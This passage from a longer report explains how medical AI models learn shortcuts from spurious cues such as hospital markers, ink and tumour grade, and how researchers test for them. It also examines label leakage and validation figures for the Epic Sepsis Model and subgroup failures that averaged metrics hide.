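| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. None of that gain carried over to Indiana. The differences within the last column are uncertain because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases, but the gap between the last two columns was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

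Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films had an inverted colour scheme. A network could distinguish the two sets of films every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the type of machine to help predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference between the films only when they inspected the images manually.

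Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, so a dermatology classifier may come to associate ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019. According to a summary in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, their classifier rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were markings beside them, and its specificity dropped significantly.

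The paper that gives this summary also kept photographs with surgical markings in its data. Its authors thought ink was less of a problem because every lesion in the data needed removal and none was harmless. The markings could still have misled their model if surgeons had outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had nearly the worst possible training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a common approach by combining 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore also distinguished positive X-rays from negative ones.

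The resulting models did well on held-out films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained models on the Valencia films, where the positives and negatives came from the same region. These models also did well on held-out films and poorly on films from elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the loss. Simpler networks lost performance too. The loss also persisted when the team counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check addressed the possibility that many infected patients in Valencia had normal-looking lungs, which no model could have classified correctly.

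In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (2024), Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

### Cancer biomarkers and tumour grade

Models can also learn shortcuts that rely on real biology, unlike hospital stamps and ink, which have no biological connection to disease. A 2026 study led by the University of Warwick examined models that predict a tumour's biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, from a microscope slide. Laboratories normally measure biomarkers directly, but predicting them from an existing slide would be faster and cheaper.

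*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood et al.) uses slides from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. The team first measured which biomarkers tend to occur together, then trained several kinds of model. Some of these used features from TITAN, a network that other researchers pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports.

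For each model, the researchers compared the AUROC across all patients with the AUROC in subgroups where a linked feature was the same for everyone. One such feature was tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks. If a model predicts a mutation mainly by recognising high-grade tumours, it should do worse when every tumour has the same grade. The table shows some of the results for models that used TITAN's features.

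| Prediction | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, one grade group |
|---|---|---|
| *TP53* mutation, breast cancer | 0.84 | About 0.73 (within each grade) |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| *TP53* mutation, endometrial cancer, original collection | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| *TP53* mutation, endometrial cancer, second collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

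The team restricted one analysis to White patients to check that demographic differences did not explain the drops in performance. Part of the drop in the breast cancer results may be due to smaller training sets, because those results come from a separate model for each grade. A mutation might also leave fainter traces in low-grade tumours, so even a model that used only those traces would do worse there. But these explanations do not easily account for the same pattern across several cancers, biomarkers and types of model.

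Another endometrial model had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the original collection and 0.36, which is worse than chance, on those in the second. Dawood attributes the fall to a difference in how often high-grade tumours carried *TP53* mutations. That is probably not the whole explanation, because all the tumours compared were high-grade and a change in a mutation's frequency does not by itself alter the AUROC.

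Using one biomarker as a shortcut to predict another matters most when the two require different drugs. In bowel cancer, mutations in the *BRAF* gene often occur alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can predict *BRAF* mutations fairly well by recognising MSI, but it is unreliable in tumours that have only one of the two. Doctors use immunotherapy for tumours with MSI and other drugs to target *BRAF* mutations, so confusing the two biomarkers could lead to the wrong treatment.

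The models also added little to the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. A University of Warwick press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives an accuracy of just over 80% for certain prediction tasks, compared with around 75% from grade alone. The study's main measure was AUROC, so these figures probably mean about 0.80 and 0.75, not percentages of correct predictions. The gain over grade is small either way.

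The authors still see uses for these models in research, screening of drug candidates, and deciding which patients to test first, provided that a laboratory test confirms the result. They also mention studies of stored samples with too little tissue for further tests. They do not consider the models a replacement for molecular testing.

### Testing whether a model relies on a cue

Shortcut learning means that a model's predictions depend on a cue correlated with the diagnosis. A claim of shortcut learning can also mean only that the cue and the diagnosis are correlated in the data, or that the model encodes the cue. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

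| Claim | Suitable test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation exists | Measure how well the cue alone predicts the diagnosis | Whether a model trained on these data picks up the cue |
| The model encodes the cue | Try to predict the cue from the model's internal numbers (probing) | Whether the cue affects the diagnosis |
| The model relies on the cue | Remove or swap the cue, or test patients who are alike in that cue | Whether the model also relies on cues that nobody has tested |

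#### Does the correlation exist?

Researchers can check a dataset for spurious correlations before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to detect particular cues, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the cue is correlated with the diagnosis. The test found that both sharpness and contrast were correlated with the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither correlation in three collections curated by medical professionals.

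A test that finds no shortcuts covers only the cues it checked. BIMCV, one of the three clean collections, supplied the positive films for DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia dataset, yet models trained on that dataset did poorly elsewhere. The negative films came from a different collection, so combining the two sources may have introduced the problem.

Zech and colleagues trained one network to recognise hospitals and a separate one to diagnose pneumonia. The hospital network's results show that the X-rays contain cues to the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used them.

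#### Does the model encode the cue?

Before an image classifier gives its final answer, it converts the film into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A probe is a second, simple model trained to predict the cue from those numbers. If it succeeds, the embedding contains information about the cue.

If most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, a probe will predict the drain better than chance even from an embedding that encodes only the collapsed lung. The probe should therefore compare patients with the same diagnosis. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) write the condition being tested as I(E;A|Y) > 0, which means that the embedding E still carries information about the cue A (here, the drain) once the diagnosis Y is known.

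Their software combines many shortcut detectors, and the results show why a positive result from just one is weak evidence. Of the 13 detectors they compared, three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. On Stanford chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 detected the patient's sex in the embeddings, depending on the network. Without the three faulty detectors, three to five of the remaining ten did.

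Even a reliable probe shows only that a model encodes the information. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

#### Does the prediction depend on the cue?

The most direct test is to change only the cue and see whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, between a COVID-19-positive film and a negative one. Inserting the marker style more common in positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and inserting the other style lowered them.

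Any edit to a film might change a network's output, so the team also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used the patient's position as a cue.

Removing a cue can introduce a new one. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied one of the 144 attention heads in their network, which determine how much weight each part of the image receives. In 62% of 200 COVID-19 films, this head gave the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice the weight of the centre. When the researchers covered the corner with a plain grey patch, the patch drew attention. Filling the area with texture from the surrounding image avoided this problem, and the weight on the lungs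 rose by about half in the affected films.

The same study shows that a model can attend to a feature without relying on it. In a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays, switching off the head changed the diagnosis in 4.9% of films with the corner pattern and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspected heads changed the diagnosis in 9.8% of films with the pattern and 11.7% of the others. If the classifier had relied on these heads to use the text, the diagnosis should have changed more often in films with the corner pattern.

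Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that a shortcut exists but tests of the output cannot detect it, because other parts of the network hold the same information. The results fit equally well with a classifier that hardly uses the text. The attention head already favoured the corner of the image when the network had been trained only on everyday photographs, so its attention alone does not show that the network learned to link text with disease. A better test would be to paint out the text and check whether the diagnosis changes.

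In stratified testing, researchers divide the patients by the cue and measure performance within each group. This requires no editing. In the chest-drain example, the rule gives every patient in a group the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 both among the 910 patients without a drain and among the 90 with one. The overall AUROC of 0.89 comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. The matched test of the hip-fracture model described earlier works on the same principle.

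This method requires someone to record the cue for every patient, and the most important group may be small. Only 20 of the 910 patients without a drain have a collapsed lung, so an estimate of sensitivity in that group would be imprecise. As with tumour grade, a fall in performance may also mean that the disease is harder to see in one group. A swap test avoids that ambiguity because it compares two versions of the same film.

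External validation reveals only the shortcuts that stop working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position differed between positive and negative films in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. Some of the performance that remained on the Valencia data may therefore have come from these cues.

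### Why heat maps are weak evidence

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, but it doesn't identify which feature in those parts the model used. A chest drain usually lies over the lung, so a pneumothorax classifier that relied on drains could produce a map with a bright patch there. Developers often present such a patch as evidence that a model uses the right features.

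Some cues, such as differences in sharpness or contrast, affect the whole film. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A cue spread this widely would not show up as a bright spot on a heat map.

The maps are also unreliable as measurements. Pathak and colleagues note that they are sensitive to technical settings and can be inaccurate. Muhumuza and Kalenzi cite a study in which different methods gave substantially different results for the same kind of medical image classifier. Researchers usually inspect maps one image at a time, so they can easily choose examples that support their expectations.

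Heat maps are useful for suggesting which image features to test. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that their heat maps often highlighted laterality markers and the shoulder region, then altered those features to see whether the predictions changed.

Achara and colleagues run a statistical test across a whole dataset instead of inspecting single maps. They train one model on balanced data, in which the suspected cue and the diagnosis are not linked, and another to predict the cue itself. They then divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each of these models and to the model under suspicion. The model under suspicion may be using the cue if its ranking resembles the cue predictor's more closely than the balanced model's ranking does. The method guards against selective choice of examples and can reveal cues that people cannot see, but someone must still name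 the cue in advance. Achara and colleagues describe the result as correlational evidence, which is weaker than evidence from a swap test.

### When a non-causal cue is useful

A cue that neither causes the disease nor results from it can still be useful if its link with the disease holds when the model is in use and it gives the user new information.

The drain rule, which identifies a collapsed lung by the presence of a chest drain, could reasonably estimate how many collapsed lungs a hospital saw last year. It would flag 90 patients when the true number was 100, but no patient's treatment would depend on the estimate. The rule is useless in the emergency department because doctors insert the drain only after diagnosing the collapse.

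A model could predict pneumonia partly from signs that an X-ray was taken with a portable machine. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, and such patients may well be more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues point out that, because this practice is common, a model using the cue might generalise well and still have limited clinical value. The doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows how ill the patient is.

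The type of machine could still help a program decide which films a radiologist should read first, since the program has no other information about how ill the patient is. In that case, developers would do better to enter the machine type as a separate input than to let the network infer it from the image. They could then see how much it affects the result and reconsider using it if the hospital starts using portable machines for healthier patients.

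Tumour grade is a legitimate predictor too, and its link with some biomarkers is biological. But a hospital that buys a slide model might be paying for a complicated estimate of something its pathologists have already recorded. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, who co-authored the Warwick study, argues that a model has not advanced the field if it adds no information beyond the grade.

Using such a model to decide which tumours to test first is safer than using it to choose a drug, because the laboratory test will correct a false alarm. But if the hospital tests only the tumours with high scores, the test will not catch the cases the model missed. A tumour with a *BRAF* mutation but no MSI could get a low score because it lacks the usual companion feature, and the patient might never have the test that would have found the mutation.

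## Wrong labels and leaked information in a sepsis alert

An order for antibiotics in a health record, like a chest drain on an X-ray, often shows that a doctor has already noticed the problem. Label leakage occurs when a model's predictors include information that exists only because clinicians already suspect or are treating the condition. A model with this fault can do well in tests without giving doctors any new information. A poorly chosen label is just as hard to spot, because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used at hundreds of US hospitals, has had both faults.

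Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Early treatment saves lives, so an alert is most useful before staff have acted. Epic Systems, which makes the model, sells medical-record software that covers 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive, as cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Version 1 of the model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs from the patient's record. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

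### A label made from bills

To train such a model, developers must decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who evaluated Epic's model, describes the company's method in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. But hospitals bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may never have been billed for it.

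Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the billing codes mark 70 of them plus 30 patients who don't have it. A model that reproduced the codes exactly would have an AUROC of 1 against the codes, but its sensitivity and PPV for actual sepsis would both be 70%. Testing it on more patients wouldn't reveal the problem if their labels came from the same codes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They replaced Epic's label with stricter criteria, counting a patient as septic only if the patient met the CDC's surveillance definition or had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

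With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18%. Of these, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. There were 2,552 sepsis cases in total, so the sensitivity was 33%. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. That point is reasonable, though finding them would have taken a lot of work. The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range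 of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but found even fewer than a third of the cases.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Later evidence supports him. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study done elsewhere that tested version 1 against diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. The patients differed too, so the label may not explain the whole difference in AUROC.

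### Scores from before and after treatment

The 2021 validation counted scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act sooner than that. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess suspected sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The team measured version 1's performance at three points in the stay, using each patient's highest score up to that point.

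| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it uses antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order can raise the score of a patient who has sepsis, but by then the doctor already suspects it.

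Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Models have less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their records at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. The researchers also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 roughly indicates how much leakage contributed. Cutting a record short may also lower any model's AUROC, because it leaves fewer scores from which to take the highest.

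Version 1's alerts came late at other hospitals too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency department visits in Houston. Half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alert had the alert only after sepsis had begun. Only 550 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis (10%) had an alert in the six hours before onset. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% rather than 10% because it leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came at some other time.

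An alert with these weaknesses can still speed up treatment. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, physicians and pharmacists saw the alerts for some emergency patients and not for others. Flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert. The trial tested the alert together with a plan for responding to it, which researchers can't do using past records alone. But in another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, the model didn't shorten the time to antibiotics.

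### What version 2 changed

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data. Version 2 combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction.

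Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in live use on 227,091 stays, including emergency visits, at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To make the results comparable, the team used the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
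|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded (first hour) | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, each prediction over 4 hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| PPV, each prediction over 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

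Version 2 is better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same patients and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. It also depends less on whether staff already suspect sepsis. When the researchers moved the cut-off for patients with sepsis back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Thresholds are harder to generalise. A threshold of 14 at Michigan identified the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far more alerts than it expected. A model trained on a hospital's own data still needed a threshold chosen for that hospital.

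Some leakage may remain, because version 2 still uses medication administration and procedures as inputs. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy in a silent trial on 198,494 stays in the Mass General Brigham system. They report no significant loss of performance when they counted only scores from before treatment. But for Sepsis-3, they had already defined onset as the first culture or antibiotic, so excluding scores after those orders could hardly have changed the result. In a more informative test, they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed, so leakage may explain only part of the fall in AUROC.

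The Sepsis-3 label also depends on clinicians. In the four-system study, a patient had a "suspected infection" only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients with untreated sepsis therefore counted as not having it, much as they would have under the billing label. Because the alerts were live, an alert could also have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

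Epic now points to version 2 when critics cite the older results. In TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, Anuja Vaidya mentions a recent AUROC of 0.65 for the adult model, taken from a meta-analysis, and quotes Epic's reply that the analysis drew largely on first-generation models. That objection is fair for hospitals that have switched, but by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, compared with 95 on version 2.

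### Cases without a usable score

The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. Version 2's scores vary too much in the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, so Epic advises hospitals to discard those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and excluded every patient who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result.

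The model could not have warned anyone about the excluded patients before onset. If they count as missed cases, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, where the exclusion removed the most cases, and to 54% at Emory, where it removed the fewest. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert. Still, a hospital that expects the model to find 60% of all its sepsis cases will get fewer. The model will miss more cases this way at hospitals that are slow to run blood counts.

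### Counting stays or counting predictions

The 60% sensitivity also depends on counting by stay. A patient with sepsis counts as found if the score reaches the threshold even once, days before onset. The researchers also judged each prediction separately. A high score then counts as correct only if sepsis begins within the next four hours, and a low score in the four hours before onset counts as a miss. With the same thresholds, sensitivity fell to between 25% and 44%.

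A hypothetical patient develops sepsis 30 hours after arriving and is scored four times an hour, which gives 120 scores before onset. The score is high for two hours on the first day, or 8 scores, and for 6 of the 16 scores in the last four hours before onset. If each stay is counted once, the model detected this patient's sepsis. Counting each prediction separately gives a sensitivity of 38%, because only 6 of the 16 scores that should have been high were high. The 8 earlier high scores also count as false alarms, although the patient did develop sepsis.

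If a high score counts as correct whenever sepsis follows later in the stay, all 120 scores should have been high, but only 14 were. Sensitivity drops to 12%, but there are no false alarms. In the real data, when the researchers extended the period to the whole stay, sensitivity by prediction also fell, to between 19% and 31%, and PPV rose from 2–4% to 13–26%.

Counting by stay suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch. Counting by prediction is better for nurses deciding whether to act on an alert, because it accounts for timing.

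Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger gap. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. They argue that the usual by-patient method overstates a model's performance partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner. Those patients stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

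Their 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that the four-system study found for predictions over four hours. The lack of local training may be one reason. Another is probably the calculation, which compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, when scores also tended to be high. This overlap raises the model's measured performance when all hours are pooled, but not when patients are compared hour by hour. The study is a preprint, so other researchers may still revise the explanation.

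### Different definitions, different hospitals

Dutta and colleagues also scored their locally trained model against three definitions of sepsis. The patients and predictions stayed the same.

| Definition | Main use | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
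| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

A hospital could therefore truthfully report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94. Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, did not give the highest AUROC. It did give the largest area under the precision-recall curve, but it also has the most cases, which raises that measure. Comparing two sepsis models means little unless both studies define sepsis the same way.

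Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 stays and visits at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very sick.

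Version 2 has the same weakness. In the Mass General Brigham data, its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. About two-thirds of patients went home from the emergency department, and it is easy to rank someone with a minor injury below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the per-stay AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for everyone. The higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where most visits lasted a few hours, may be partly due to the same easy comparisons.

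### How many alerts per case

With a 12-hour horizon, staff in the four-system study would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Version 2 finds more cases per flagged stay than version 1 did, but it doesn't necessarily flag fewer stays. At Michigan, version 2 has to flag about 19% of stays to find 60% of cases. In the 2021 study, version 1 flagged 18% of stays and found 33% of cases. The two studies used different patients and definitions, so the comparison is rough.

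Raising the alert threshold reduces the number of alerts but makes them less timely. In 2021 Epic correctly objected that researchers had set the threshold too low and produced too many alerts. When a later study used a higher one, Epic replied, also correctly, that this made the alerts less timely, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports.

Hospitals can also mute a patient's alerts for a few hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. An early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have come just before sepsis began.

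Hospitals often screen for sepsis with simple checklists, so the fair comparison for Epic's model may be with other alerts. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says that the company's own analysis found the model flagged 27% fewer patients than one common checklist and was more sensitive.

Epic's separate model for children produces an even larger share of false alarms. TechTarget reports that researchers tested it on 166,943 emergency visits, 189 of which involved sepsis. The model detected 36% of those cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply a specificity of about 99%, so the high share of false alarms was mainly due to how rare sepsis was. Rarity does not explain the missed cases, which the model failed to detect at its alert setting.

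### Health cost as a substitute for need

A poor label can cause harm without any leakage. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care.

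The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 18% to 47%. Testing the model against cost could not have revealed the problem, because its cost predictions were accurate. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' chronic illnesses. Retraining the model on a label that included health as well as cost removed most of the bias.

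## Patient groups whose errors the average score hides

The health-cost model disadvantaged Black patients because it was trained to predict the wrong label. A model trained to predict the right label can also fail a group of patients, and if the group is small, the failure will hardly change the overall score.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and in 100 of them it looks unusual on an X-ray. A classifier finds 840 of the 900 ordinary cases and 60 of the 100 unusual ones, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. An updated version finds 864 ordinary cases and 40 unusual ones. Overall sensitivity rises to 90.4%, but the classifier now misses 60 of the unusual cases instead of 40.

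If hospital records identify the group, for example by age, sex or race, researchers can calculate a separate score for it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports such scores for classifiers trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The share of sick patients the classifiers missed differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over.

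Nobody can split results by an unrecorded feature, such as a disease subtype without its own code or, in the earlier example, the presence of a chest drain.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to find the cases that don't fit a shortcut, without using group labels. A trained network tends to classify the cases that fit the shortcut by one shared rule and to learn the exceptions one by one, so a fixed disturbance to the inputs flips far more of its answers on the exceptions. On Waterbirds, a non-medical benchmark, using these flips to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57% to 81%, compared with 86% when the true groups were known. On medical images, the same test might also flag rare diseases and wrong labels, since a network may have to learn those individually too.

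### Whether the best model stays the best

Developers usually choose the model that is most accurate on held-out patients, and hope that it will also be the most accurate elsewhere. Earlier research supports this hope. When researchers test many models on data from two sources, the models that are more accurate on the first source are usually more accurate on the second, though all of them may lose accuracy there. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, because the models lie close to a straight line when their accuracy on one source is plotted against their accuracy on the other, using suitable scales.

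Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that ranked higher because of a shortcut should drop in the ranking when the shortcut stops working. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported exceptions, found by testing a more varied set of models. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ranking of models can hold for all patients together and still reverse for a large share of them. A hypothetical example with 1,000 patients at the second hospital shows how.

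| Model | First hospital | Second hospital, all patients | 700 of those patients | The other 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84.5% | 95% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 80.5% | 85% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 76.5% | 75% | 80% |

Model A has the highest overall accuracy at both hospitals but is the worst of the three for 300 patients. In this example, the two groups are already known. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote an algorithm, OODSelect, to search for such a group when nobody has labelled it, and applied it to chest X-rays. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a source the models did not train on.)

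1. The team trained 1,800 classifiers to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, using four public collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The classifiers differed in network design, starting weights and training settings.
2. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out X-rays from the same four collections.
3. They ran every model on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, from Boston, and recorded a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
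4. They chose a subset size S and gave each X-ray *j* a weight s*ⱼ* between 0 (leave out) and 1 (include). An optimiser then adjusted the weights to minimise

   corr(a, b) + λ(S − Σs*ⱼ*)²

Here, a is the list of accuracies from step 2, b is the list of accuracies on the weighted Boston X-rays, and λ is a positive number. The first term is lowest when the models that did best in step 2 do worst on the chosen X-rays. The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S. In step 5, they measured the correlation again using models that had not been used to choose the X-rays.

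The table gives the correlations from step 5 for several subset sizes. A value near 1 means the models largely kept their ranking, and a value near −1 means the ranking reversed. The last two columns are for comparison, one using X-rays picked at random and the other using the X-rays the models most often got wrong.

| X-rays in subset | Chosen by OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
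| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The 6% comes from sketches of everyday objects and the 75% from chest X-rays. For microscope slides of possible tumours, the figures were about 25% at one hospital and 40% at another.

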